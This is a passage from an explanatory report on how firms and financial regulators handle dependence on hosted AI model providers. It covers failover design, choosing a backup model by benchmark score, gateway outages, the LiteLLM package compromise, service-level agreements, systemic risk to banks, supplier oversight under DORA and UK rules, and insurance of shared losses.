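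Switching providers is riskier when an agent is partway through a job. Suppose an agent has sent a customer a $40 refund and is about to confirm it by email when Claude fails. If the backup restarts the job, it may send another $40. Tauschek recommends two safeguards, checkpoints and idempotent operations. A checkpoint is a record of each finished step, kept outside the provider, so that the backup can continue from the email. An idempotent operation has the same effect however many times it runs. For example, the payment system could give every refund a number and ignore a second request with the same number.

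A firm can find many of these faults before an outage. Ticong suggests temporarily removing the main model from a workflow and checking whether employees can finish the same task without asking for new access, rebuilding prompts or waiting for engineers. Tauschek would also measure the quality and cost of the backup's answers, and how well the switch back to the main provider works. It helps to keep the instructions for all this somewhere that doesn't depend on the failed service.

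### Choosing a substitute by score

Testing every possible backup model is slow, so a firm needs a shortlist. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (Hudson, 2026) proposes a way to make one from published test results. It covers 288 models and 452 benchmarks as of June 2026. Hudson works at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, but the paper uses only public data and doesn't describe the bank's own systems.

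Hudson first links each benchmark to types of work, such as processing information, and links those to areas of banking, such as payments or compliance. Every pair of models that took the same benchmark then counts as a match, which the higher scorer wins. Repeated matches produce ratings, much as in chess. A benchmark has more influence on the ratings if it still separates the best models, if many recent models have taken it and if the newest ones are among them. Hudson then puts the ratings on a common scale:

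score = 50 + 10 × (model's rating − average rating) ÷ standard deviation.

A score of 50 is average, and each ten points is one standard deviation, a measure of how widely the ratings spread. If the scores follow a bell curve, a model at 70 scores higher than about 98% of models, one at 68 higher than about 96%, and one at 60 higher than about 84%.

To choose a fallback, the bank would start with the next-highest-scoring models from other providers in the relevant area and rule out any that fell too far behind. Hudson calls a two-point drop "materially different" from a ten-point one, and suggests that a bank take the size of the drop into account when it decides how much operational risk to accept. If only one provider's models score high enough for several important jobs, the bank also learns how much it depends on that provider.

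Small gaps in score deserve little weight. Hudson notes that an established model's score typically moves by up to two points when new data comes in, so a two-point gap could disappear at the next update. A match won by 0.1 percentage points also counts the same as one won by 20. The area scores are averages by default, so a model with 80 on one type of work and 40 on another gets the same area score as a model with 60 on both. A bank that needed both types of work could pick a fallback that fails at one of them.

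The public evidence is also weakest on compliance and the detection of financial crime, where banks most need it. Few benchmarks test either, and none of the scores shows whether a model follows a particular country's rules. Many results come from the companies that made the models. Hudson checked that the rankings stayed similar under different ways of weighting the benchmarks, but did not test whether high-scoring substitutes performed well in an actual failover. The method is best for deciding which models to test. It can't show whether a backup makes the same mistakes as the main model, and although it requires a different provider for the backup, the two providers may still share a data centre.

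Hudson also found that the gap between the best open-weight and the best proprietary models narrowed substantially between January 2023 and June 2026 on the two types of work the paper charts, working with computers and solving problems. Open-weight models were level or ahead in some banking areas. They are therefore more plausible backups than they were in 2023, although a firm still has to find the machines to run them.

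### When the gateway fails

A gateway protects a firm from its providers' failures but adds a service that can fail. The gateway company OpenRouter had two outages within three days in February 2026 (OpenRouter, 2026). It checks customers' keys against a cache (a fast temporary copy of its database) that another company supplies. At 5:27 UTC on 17 February the cache dropped its connections to the database, and about 20% of requests failed. The cache began to recover at 5:40, but it had lost its data, so every request went to the database and overloaded it. Between 80% and 90% of requests then failed until 6:05.

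OpenRouter blamed an attack that happened to be flooding its systems with traffic at the time, so it worked first on its defences against such attacks. On 19 February the cache failed again without an attack, and customers had problems for another 35 minutes. OpenRouter then added circuit breakers that refill the cache in a controlled way.

During both outages many customers received error 401, "User not found", which normally means an API key is wrong. Some wasted time checking their own settings. The error also would not have triggered a switch to a backup in software that treats a 401 as a fault in its own request. OpenRouter now returns error 503, "service unavailable", in these cases.

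A gateway is worth having only if it prevents more downtime than it causes. The table compares a provider with and without a gateway that is available 99.9% of the time. In each case the backup is as reliable as the main provider, and a tenth of each one's downtime comes from a cause they share.

| Provider's availability | Provider alone | With gateway and backup |
|---|---|---|
| 99.5% (Claude API, September 2026) | 43.8 hours a year | 13.3 hours a year |
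| 99.94% (OpenAI's APIs, September 2026) | 5.3 hours a year | 9.3 hours a year |

The gateway removes about 30 hours of downtime a year when the main provider is available 99.5% of the time. When the provider is available 99.94% of the time, the gateway adds four hours, because it is down more often than the provider. An application avoids most of that extra downtime if it can call its main provider directly when the gateway fails. The availability figures come from Notebookcheck and cover only 90 days each.

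A gateway also puts a firm's secrets in one place, because it holds the keys to every provider the firm uses. LiteLLM is open-source software that companies install to run their own gateway. On 24 March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions of it, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the public index where Python programmers download software. They had apparently stolen publishing credentials through Trivy, a tool that LiteLLM used to scan its releases for security problems. The malicious versions searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and any keys stored in a machine's settings, and sent them to the attackers, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026).

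Accounts of the attack's scale differ. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives over 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions in two hours and 32 minutes. FutureSearch, which searched PyPI's download logs, found 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes, and LiteLLM also gave a window of about 40 minutes. PyPI estimates that people normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute. At that rate, about 46% of installations during the attack took a malicious version on PyPI's figures, and about 60% on FutureSearch's. Either way, around half of the installations fetched whichever version was newest.

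LiteLLM told anyone who had installed either version to treat every credential on the affected machine as stolen and replace it. A firm with three providers therefore had to change the keys to all three at once, including the backup's. Companies that ran LiteLLM's official packaged image were safe because it specified fixed versions of its components. PyPI recommends fixing versions this way and waiting perhaps three days before installing any new release. Three days would have been enough by any of the three accounts of the incident. Waiting can also delay urgent security fixes, so PyPI advises firms to handle those separately.

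### What service-level agreements promise

A service-level agreement entitles a customer to compensation for some downtime, usually a discount on future bills. Customers who buy from a large cloud company generally get a stronger promise than those who pay the model's developer by the token.

Amazon promises 99.9% monthly availability in each region, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement* (2023). The consultancy Redress Compliance reports that Azure also promises 99.9%. Google promises 99.5% for most Gemini models and 95% for a group it designates for "shorter availability", according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Online Inference API on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Service Level Agreement*. In a 30-day month, 99.9% allows 43 minutes of downtime, 99.5% allows 3.6 hours and 95% allows 36 hours.

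The developers promise less to ordinary customers. OpenAI's promise of 99.9% availability applies to its Scale Tier, where enterprise customers buy capacity in advance for at least 30 days, according to OpenAI's *Scale Tier for API Customers*. The newest model on the Scale Tier price list is GPT-5.5. Anthropic's standard service offers "best-effort availability", with no target figure. Its Priority Tier aims for 99.5%, but Anthropic no longer sells it, and it excludes newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, according to Anthropic's *Service tiers*.

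| Service | Monthly promise | Credit, as a share of the month's charge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and other models on Amazon Bedrock | 99.9% | 10%, 25% or 100% |
| OpenAI's models on Azure | 99.9% | 10% to 25% |
| Gemini on Google Cloud | 99.5% or 95% | 10%, 25% or 50% |
| OpenAI Scale Tier | 99.9% | Not listed |
| Anthropic standard service | None | None listed |

Three large cloud companies averaged around 99.97% uptime in 2024, according to Runtime's *As AI adoption surges, AI uptime remains a big problem*. That is about 2.6 hours of downtime a year. The Uptime Institute calculated that the Claude API had about 20 hours of downtime in the 90 days to late April 2026.

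Each company counts failures differently, so the percentages are not directly comparable. Amazon averages the success rate over five-minute intervals, so partial failures count in proportion. Google counts a minute only if more than 5% of requests fail and the failures continue at that rate for at least five consecutive minutes. A service that failed completely for four minutes out of every ten would have no downtime under Google's definition.

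Amazon also treats any interval in which a customer sends no requests as fully available, which can penalise a customer for having a backup. Suppose Bedrock fails for eight hours in a 30-day month. A customer whose requests kept failing would record 98.9% availability and could claim a 25% credit. A customer whose gateway moved everything to a backup within five minutes would record 99.99% and get no credit. The gateway could preserve the claim by still sending Bedrock a test request every minute, because every request in those intervals would then fail.

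Customers also have to claim the money. Amazon requires them to submit a log of the errors and the availability in every affected five-minute interval by the end of the second billing cycle after the incident. Google allows 30 days to file a claim. According to Redress Compliance, a claim on Azure is likely to fail unless the customer opened a support case during the outage.

The credits are small compared with the possible losses. In the earlier example of a company whose AI system handles 250 calls an hour, an eight-hour outage would affect 2,000 calls and lose 600 of them. If the company spends $10,000 a month on Bedrock, its credit would be $2,500, or about $4 for each lost call. Under both Amazon's and Google's agreements, the credit is the customer's only compensation for missed availability, although Amazon's allows other contract terms to override this.

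Of the five kinds of failure, these agreements cover only outages. A silent change doesn't count as an error. Amazon counts only error 500, which leaves out the 404 that usually follows a model's retirement. Both companies exclude causes outside their reasonable control, which could include a government order. Amazon also excludes its own suspension of a customer, and Google excludes errors caused by its usage limits. A firm that wants protection against the other kinds of failure has to negotiate it, for example by getting the provider to promise a period of continued service.

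### The case for staying with one provider

Reserved backup capacity is expensive. To guarantee that GPT-5.4 could take over the shop's 300 questions a minute, the shop would have to buy Scale Tier capacity, which costs $300 a day for each 50,000 tokens a minute. Each output token counts as six. If a question uses 3,800 input tokens and 200 output tokens, it counts as 5,000, and the shop needs 1.5 million a minute:

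1,500,000 ÷ 50,000 × $300 = $9,000 a day.

That comes to about $3.3 million a year. If the main provider is down for 44 hours in that time, the shop pays roughly $75,000 for each hour the backup covers. Few firms would pay that. Paying by the token costs nothing until the backup is in use, but it doesn't guarantee capacity during an outage, when other customers want it too.

Keeping a second model also requires more testing, because each model needs its own prompts, saved test cases and security review. Hudson lists supplier checks, data agreements and access controls that a regulated firm must complete before it can evaluate a new provider's model. Models last about 16 months. If the bank that needs four months to approve a model kept two, it would spend eight of every 16 months reviewing them, and its staff would have less time to improve the one it uses most.

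Preparing for outages can also mean weaker results on ordinary days. Code that runs on two providers' models has to avoid features that only one of them offers. Some firms also send the backup a share of live work to test it continuously. Suppose the call-handling company sends 10% of its AI calls to a backup that resolves 76% of them, while its main model resolves 80%. At 250 calls an hour around the clock, the backup gets 219,000 calls a year and fails to resolve 8,760 that the main model would have resolved. In the earlier example, 40 hours of outages lost 3,000 calls. An unresolved call does less harm than a lost one because it can go to a member of staff, but there are almost three times as many, so the company should compare the two before it splits its traffic. At 1% of calls, the backup would still get 21,900 a year, enough to test it, and only 876 more would go unresolved.

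Relying on one provider is easiest to justify when work can wait. If a model that summarises internal reports fails for three hours, queueing the work does little harm, and staff can read the reports themselves. Tauschek therefore recommends that companies sort their AI uses by how much harm an interruption would do, and decide for each one whether to queue the work, use a smaller model or return to manual methods. A second provider is easier to justify for a chatbot that answers customers directly, and easiest for work that must also continue through a withdrawal, because work cannot be queued for 18 days.

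## Whether shared providers are a systemic risk

Systemic risk is the risk that one failure harms many firms at once, in a way that none of them could have prevented alone. A firm that arranges a backup, for example, can't control how many other firms arrange the same one. Financial regulators have studied this risk most closely, because banks lend to one another and rely on one another's payments, so trouble at many banks soon reaches their customers.

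### What financial regulators have found

The European Central Bank's *The rise of artificial intelligence* (Leitner, Singh and colleagues, 2024) warned that wide use of AI from a few suppliers could increase operational risk and make some suppliers too big to fail, so that governments would feel obliged to rescue them. By September 2026, nearly nine in ten of the euro area's significant banks were using generative AI, according to *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026).

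The ECB returned to the subject on 18 November 2026 with Weistroffer's *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), the paper mainly argues that banks and asset managers can share a risk even when they use AI for different tasks, such as credit scoring and fraud detection. Banks are also exposed through borrowers who rely on the same few model and cloud companies. In the foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), Vice-President Boris Vujčić named "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers" as a source of operational risk for companies and public authorities.

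Eight days later the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warned that AI was tying the financial system together more closely "through common technologies and providers". The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the EU's financial system as a whole, had concentrated on cyberattacks in its July report, published six days after customers regained access to Claude Fable 5. But it also warned of "strategic dependency and geopolitical risks", because the leading AI companies are outside the EU, according to PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System* (2026).

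No failure of an AI provider has yet caused a financial crisis, so the case that shared providers are a systemic risk depends on how exposed firms are. The best figures come from a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which the Bank published in October as *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). The table combines results reported in DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) and Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026). High-materiality systems are those that firms rate as most important.

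| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI systems supplied by third parties | 33% | 39% |
| AI systems rated high-materiality | 16% | 7% |
| High-materiality systems supplied by third parties | 35% | 53% |

Multiplying the last two rows shows that high-materiality third-party systems fell from about 5.6% of all reported AI systems to 3.7%. But their number must have risen by more than 50%, because the survey counted more high-materiality systems in 2026 than in 2024 and the third-party share of them was 1.5 times as large.

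The regulators caution that the two surveys covered different firms. Only 196 firms replied in 2026, and 105 of them answered the full set of questions. A third-party system may also come from a small specialist and use no hosted model. The survey's clearest evidence of concentration is in cloud and computing, the layer below the models, where the three largest suppliers account for 79% of reported relationships.

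### How one failure could reach many firms

Sharing a provider can make many services stop at the same time. Suppose 100 banks check payments for fraud with a hosted model that is down 0.5% of the time. If they all use one provider, they all lose their checks for the same 44 hours a year. If they are spread evenly over ten providers that fail independently, each bank still loses 44 hours, but at least half of the banks are down at the same time for less than a second a year on average. Sharing one provider doesn't increase the average bank's downtime, but it can leave customers with no other way to pay, because someone whose card fails at one bank can't use another bank's card if both have stopped.

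Firms that share a model can also make the same errors. Suppose each of five banks wrongly rejects 4% of sound small businesses that apply for a loan. If the banks use different models that make unrelated mistakes, the chance that all five reject a given sound business is 0.04⁵, or about one in ten million. If all five use the same model in the same way, the chance is one in 25. Real cases would fall between these extremes, because banks use different data and instructions, and different models also share some mistakes.

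A shared error may last longer than an outage, and UK firms are poorly placed to notice such an error. Only 24% reported deep knowledge of their third-party systems, compared with 77% for systems they had built themselves, and 81% relied on the vendor's assurances and contract terms. A witness told a UK parliamentary committee that managers "may have imperfect sight into the models" when a third party supplies them.

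Finally, losses can happen at the same time. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the whole financial system, warned in November that AI agents reacting to similar information could speed up movements of deposits and investments. This could happen even if every agent did what its owner wanted, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). If customers withdraw £3 billion from a bank evenly over 30 days, the bank has to find £100 million a day, but if their agents all move the money on the first morning, it has to find the full £3 billion that morning.

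An outage could cause a milder version of the same problem. Companies that lost sales in the same week would draw on their credit lines and file insurance claims that week, with the same banks and insurers.

### Who oversees the suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, puts most of its duties on financial firms. They must keep a register of their technology contracts, report major incidents, test their systems, and have a plan for leaving any supplier that supports a critical or important function. The largest firms must also let testers attack their live systems at least once every three years.

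DORA also lets the EU's authorities for banking, insurance and securities designate critical suppliers and oversee them directly. When choosing, they consider how much harm a large failure would do, how important the dependent firms are, and how easily those firms could find a substitute. Their first list, from November 2025, had 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

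The UK has a separate regime for critical third parties. The Treasury designates them, and the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority (which supervises banks and insurers) and the FCA oversee them together. A designated supplier must assess its own resilience, test how it would cope with severe disruption and report serious incidents. Financial firms must still check their suppliers and plan for a supplier's failure.

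| | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| First designations | November 2025 | July 2026 |
| Number | 19 on the first list | 9 by 17 November 2026 |
| Cloud companies | Include Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle | Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle |
| OpenAI or Anthropic | Not on the first list | No |

The UK's other five critical third parties are BlackRock, the data company Bloomberg, and the financial-software and payments companies Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, according to Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026).

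Three companies that sell hosted models are on both lists, but as cloud companies. UK oversight covers only specific services that matter to the whole system, so Google Cloud's designation doesn't by itself mean that regulators oversee Gemini. A bank that buys Claude through Amazon depends partly on a designated supplier, unlike one that buys it directly from Anthropic. Both banks would have lost Fable 5 on the same evening in June 2026.

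Parliament's Treasury Committee wanted the government to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026. On 1 April, Breeden (2026) replied for the Bank of England in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* that an AI provider could be designated if its failure would threaten financial stability. The Treasury has since made nine designations and expects the total to stay small.

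### What resilience tests leave out

The same committee recommended stress tests specific to AI. Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, rejected the committee's criticism that regulators were taking a "wait and see" approach. The Bank was analysing how AI might affect the economy and markets, and was still working to include AI in its cyber and operational tests. A joint taskforce of regulators and firms had published two severe scenarios for firms to rehearse, but both concern attackers who use AI, so a bank could prepare for both without considering what would happen if its own model became unavailable.

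The way firms choose what to test may also leave AI out. UK rules have firms identify their important business services, such as making payments, and test whether they can keep disruption within set limits. An AI tool gets tested if the firm recognises that one of these services depends on it. But operations and IT account for about 31% of the AI systems in the survey, and many of these support services indirectly. For example, a bank's engineers might use a coding assistant to find faults in the payment system. Payments run without the assistant, so a test of payments may ignore it. If both fail on the same day, the repair takes longer than the bank planned.

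Reuters reported in October that the Bank of England and the ECB were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*). Many banks have more basic problems to fix. The ECB's latest supervisory review found weaknesses in cybersecurity and technology at 92% of lenders (Walker, 2026, *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*).

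### Insuring a loss that everyone has at once

Insurance works by spreading losses that happen to different people at different times. Suppose an insurer sells each of 1,000 firms a policy that pays $100,000 if an AI failure stops its business, and each firm has a 1% chance of claiming in a year. The insurer expects ten claims totaling $1 million, so the basic price is $1,000 a policy.

If the firms' failures are independent, the insurer would receive more than 20 claims in a year less than once every 500 years. It can hold $2 million to be safe. If its investors want 8% a year for tying up that money, each policy costs $1,160.

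Now suppose that all 1,000 firms use one provider, and the 1% is the chance that this provider fails badly. The insurer still pays an average of $1 million a year, but it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $100 million in the other. Holding $100 million in reserve costs $8 million a year, which raises the price of a policy to $9,000. Few firms would pay $9,000 a year for a 1% chance of receiving $100,000.

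The risk is harder to see when firms depend partly on a shared provider. If only a tenth of each firm's risk comes from that provider, a year with $100 million in losses occurs once in 1,000 years. EU rules require insurers to hold enough capital for the worst year in 200, so an insurer holding about $2 million could comply and still be ruined by one event.

An insurer could limit the damage by covering customers of different providers, but it would need to know which provider each customer relies on. Trout and colleagues found that nobody systematically tracks this for AI agents. Asking customers only partly solves the problem, because a firm may not know which model its software supplier uses.

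Insurers can also cap what they pay for one event or exclude shared failures. Many business interruption policies start paying only after a waiting period, often about eight hours. Under such a policy, a firm would have received nothing for OpenAI's December 2024 outage, which lasted under four and a half hours, and at most seven hours' losses for the June 2025 outage. The 18-day withdrawal of Fable 5 lasted longer than the waiting period, but insurers commonly exclude losses from government action. These terms keep the insurer solvent by leaving customers to bear the shared loss.

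### The case against

The evidence on outages supports those who doubt that shared providers are a systemic risk. Most incidents that AI providers reported up to August 2024 ended within two hours, and a bank can usually hold a batch of loan applications for that long.

Few critical functions seem to depend on AI that works without human involvement. In the UK survey, 80% of the firms that answered in full used agents to support decisions, but only 2%, about two firms, had given them broad autonomy. No more than 9% expected agents to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers within a year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide trades, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese account of a Financial Times report. The Financial Policy Committee also considers the use of agents in systemically important functions to be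 limited.

A survey that counts firms can't show how much damage a failure would do. A failure of autonomous agents at two of the largest clearing banks would do harm that the same failure at two small brokers would not. Firms also expect their dependence to become more dangerous, with 40% rating critical third-party dependencies a high or severe concern now and 63% giving that rating for the next one to three years.

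Sceptics also argue that customers can replace a model, as developers did within a day of losing Fable 5. But those developers only had to select another Claude model, whereas the Pentagon took seven months to replace Claude. A bank with a long approval process would also be slow to switch, and switching gets harder if every customer tries it at once.

Designation also has drawbacks. UK regulators are consulting until 19 January 2027 on how to recover the cost of overseeing critical third parties, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026). A flat fee could hurt a small model developer far more than Microsoft, but small developers are unlikely to be designated. The greater danger to competition is that banks may treat designation as a seal of approval and avoid suppliers without it, although UK regulators stress that designation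 is not authorisation. The first UK designations took effect only in July 2026, too recently to show whether banks have changed how they choose suppliers. The trade body techUK argues that British finance can be secure without owning its technology if firms keep control and a choice of suppliers, which is also an argument against any rule that narrows that choice.

### Which failures last long enough to matter

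The sceptics' figures on duration cover only outages, and other failures last much longer. In 2025, a routing fault made Claude's answers worse for some customers for about a month before Anthropic began to deploy a fix. Fable 5 was unavailable for 18 days. Anthropic gives 60 days' notice before retiring a model, which is half the time the bank in the earlier example needs to approve a replacement.

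An outage at one model provider is therefore the most visible example of systemic risk, but also the weakest. A long cloud failure is a stronger example. Amazon's in October 2025 lasted more than 14 hours and affected many kinds of business, and regulators have designated the cloud companies. A lasting error in a widely used model, or a government order against a provider, could affect more firms for longer. Current oversight is least suited to these two cases. The UK regime covers the resilience of a supplier's services, but a model that gives bad answers may still be running, and testing would not have prevented the government order of June 2026.

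The size of the risk depends on how many critical functions would stop if one model provider failed, and how long firms would take to replace it. The ECB's paper calls for better data on AI use, and DORA's registers could supply some of it. Firms must record which suppliers support their critical functions, including important subcontractors, and DORA defines technology services broadly enough to cover a hosted model. Supervisors could count how many banks list the same model provider, including those that buy from it through a cloud provider. The registers won't show how long a replacement would take, which firms can find out only by trying to switch.
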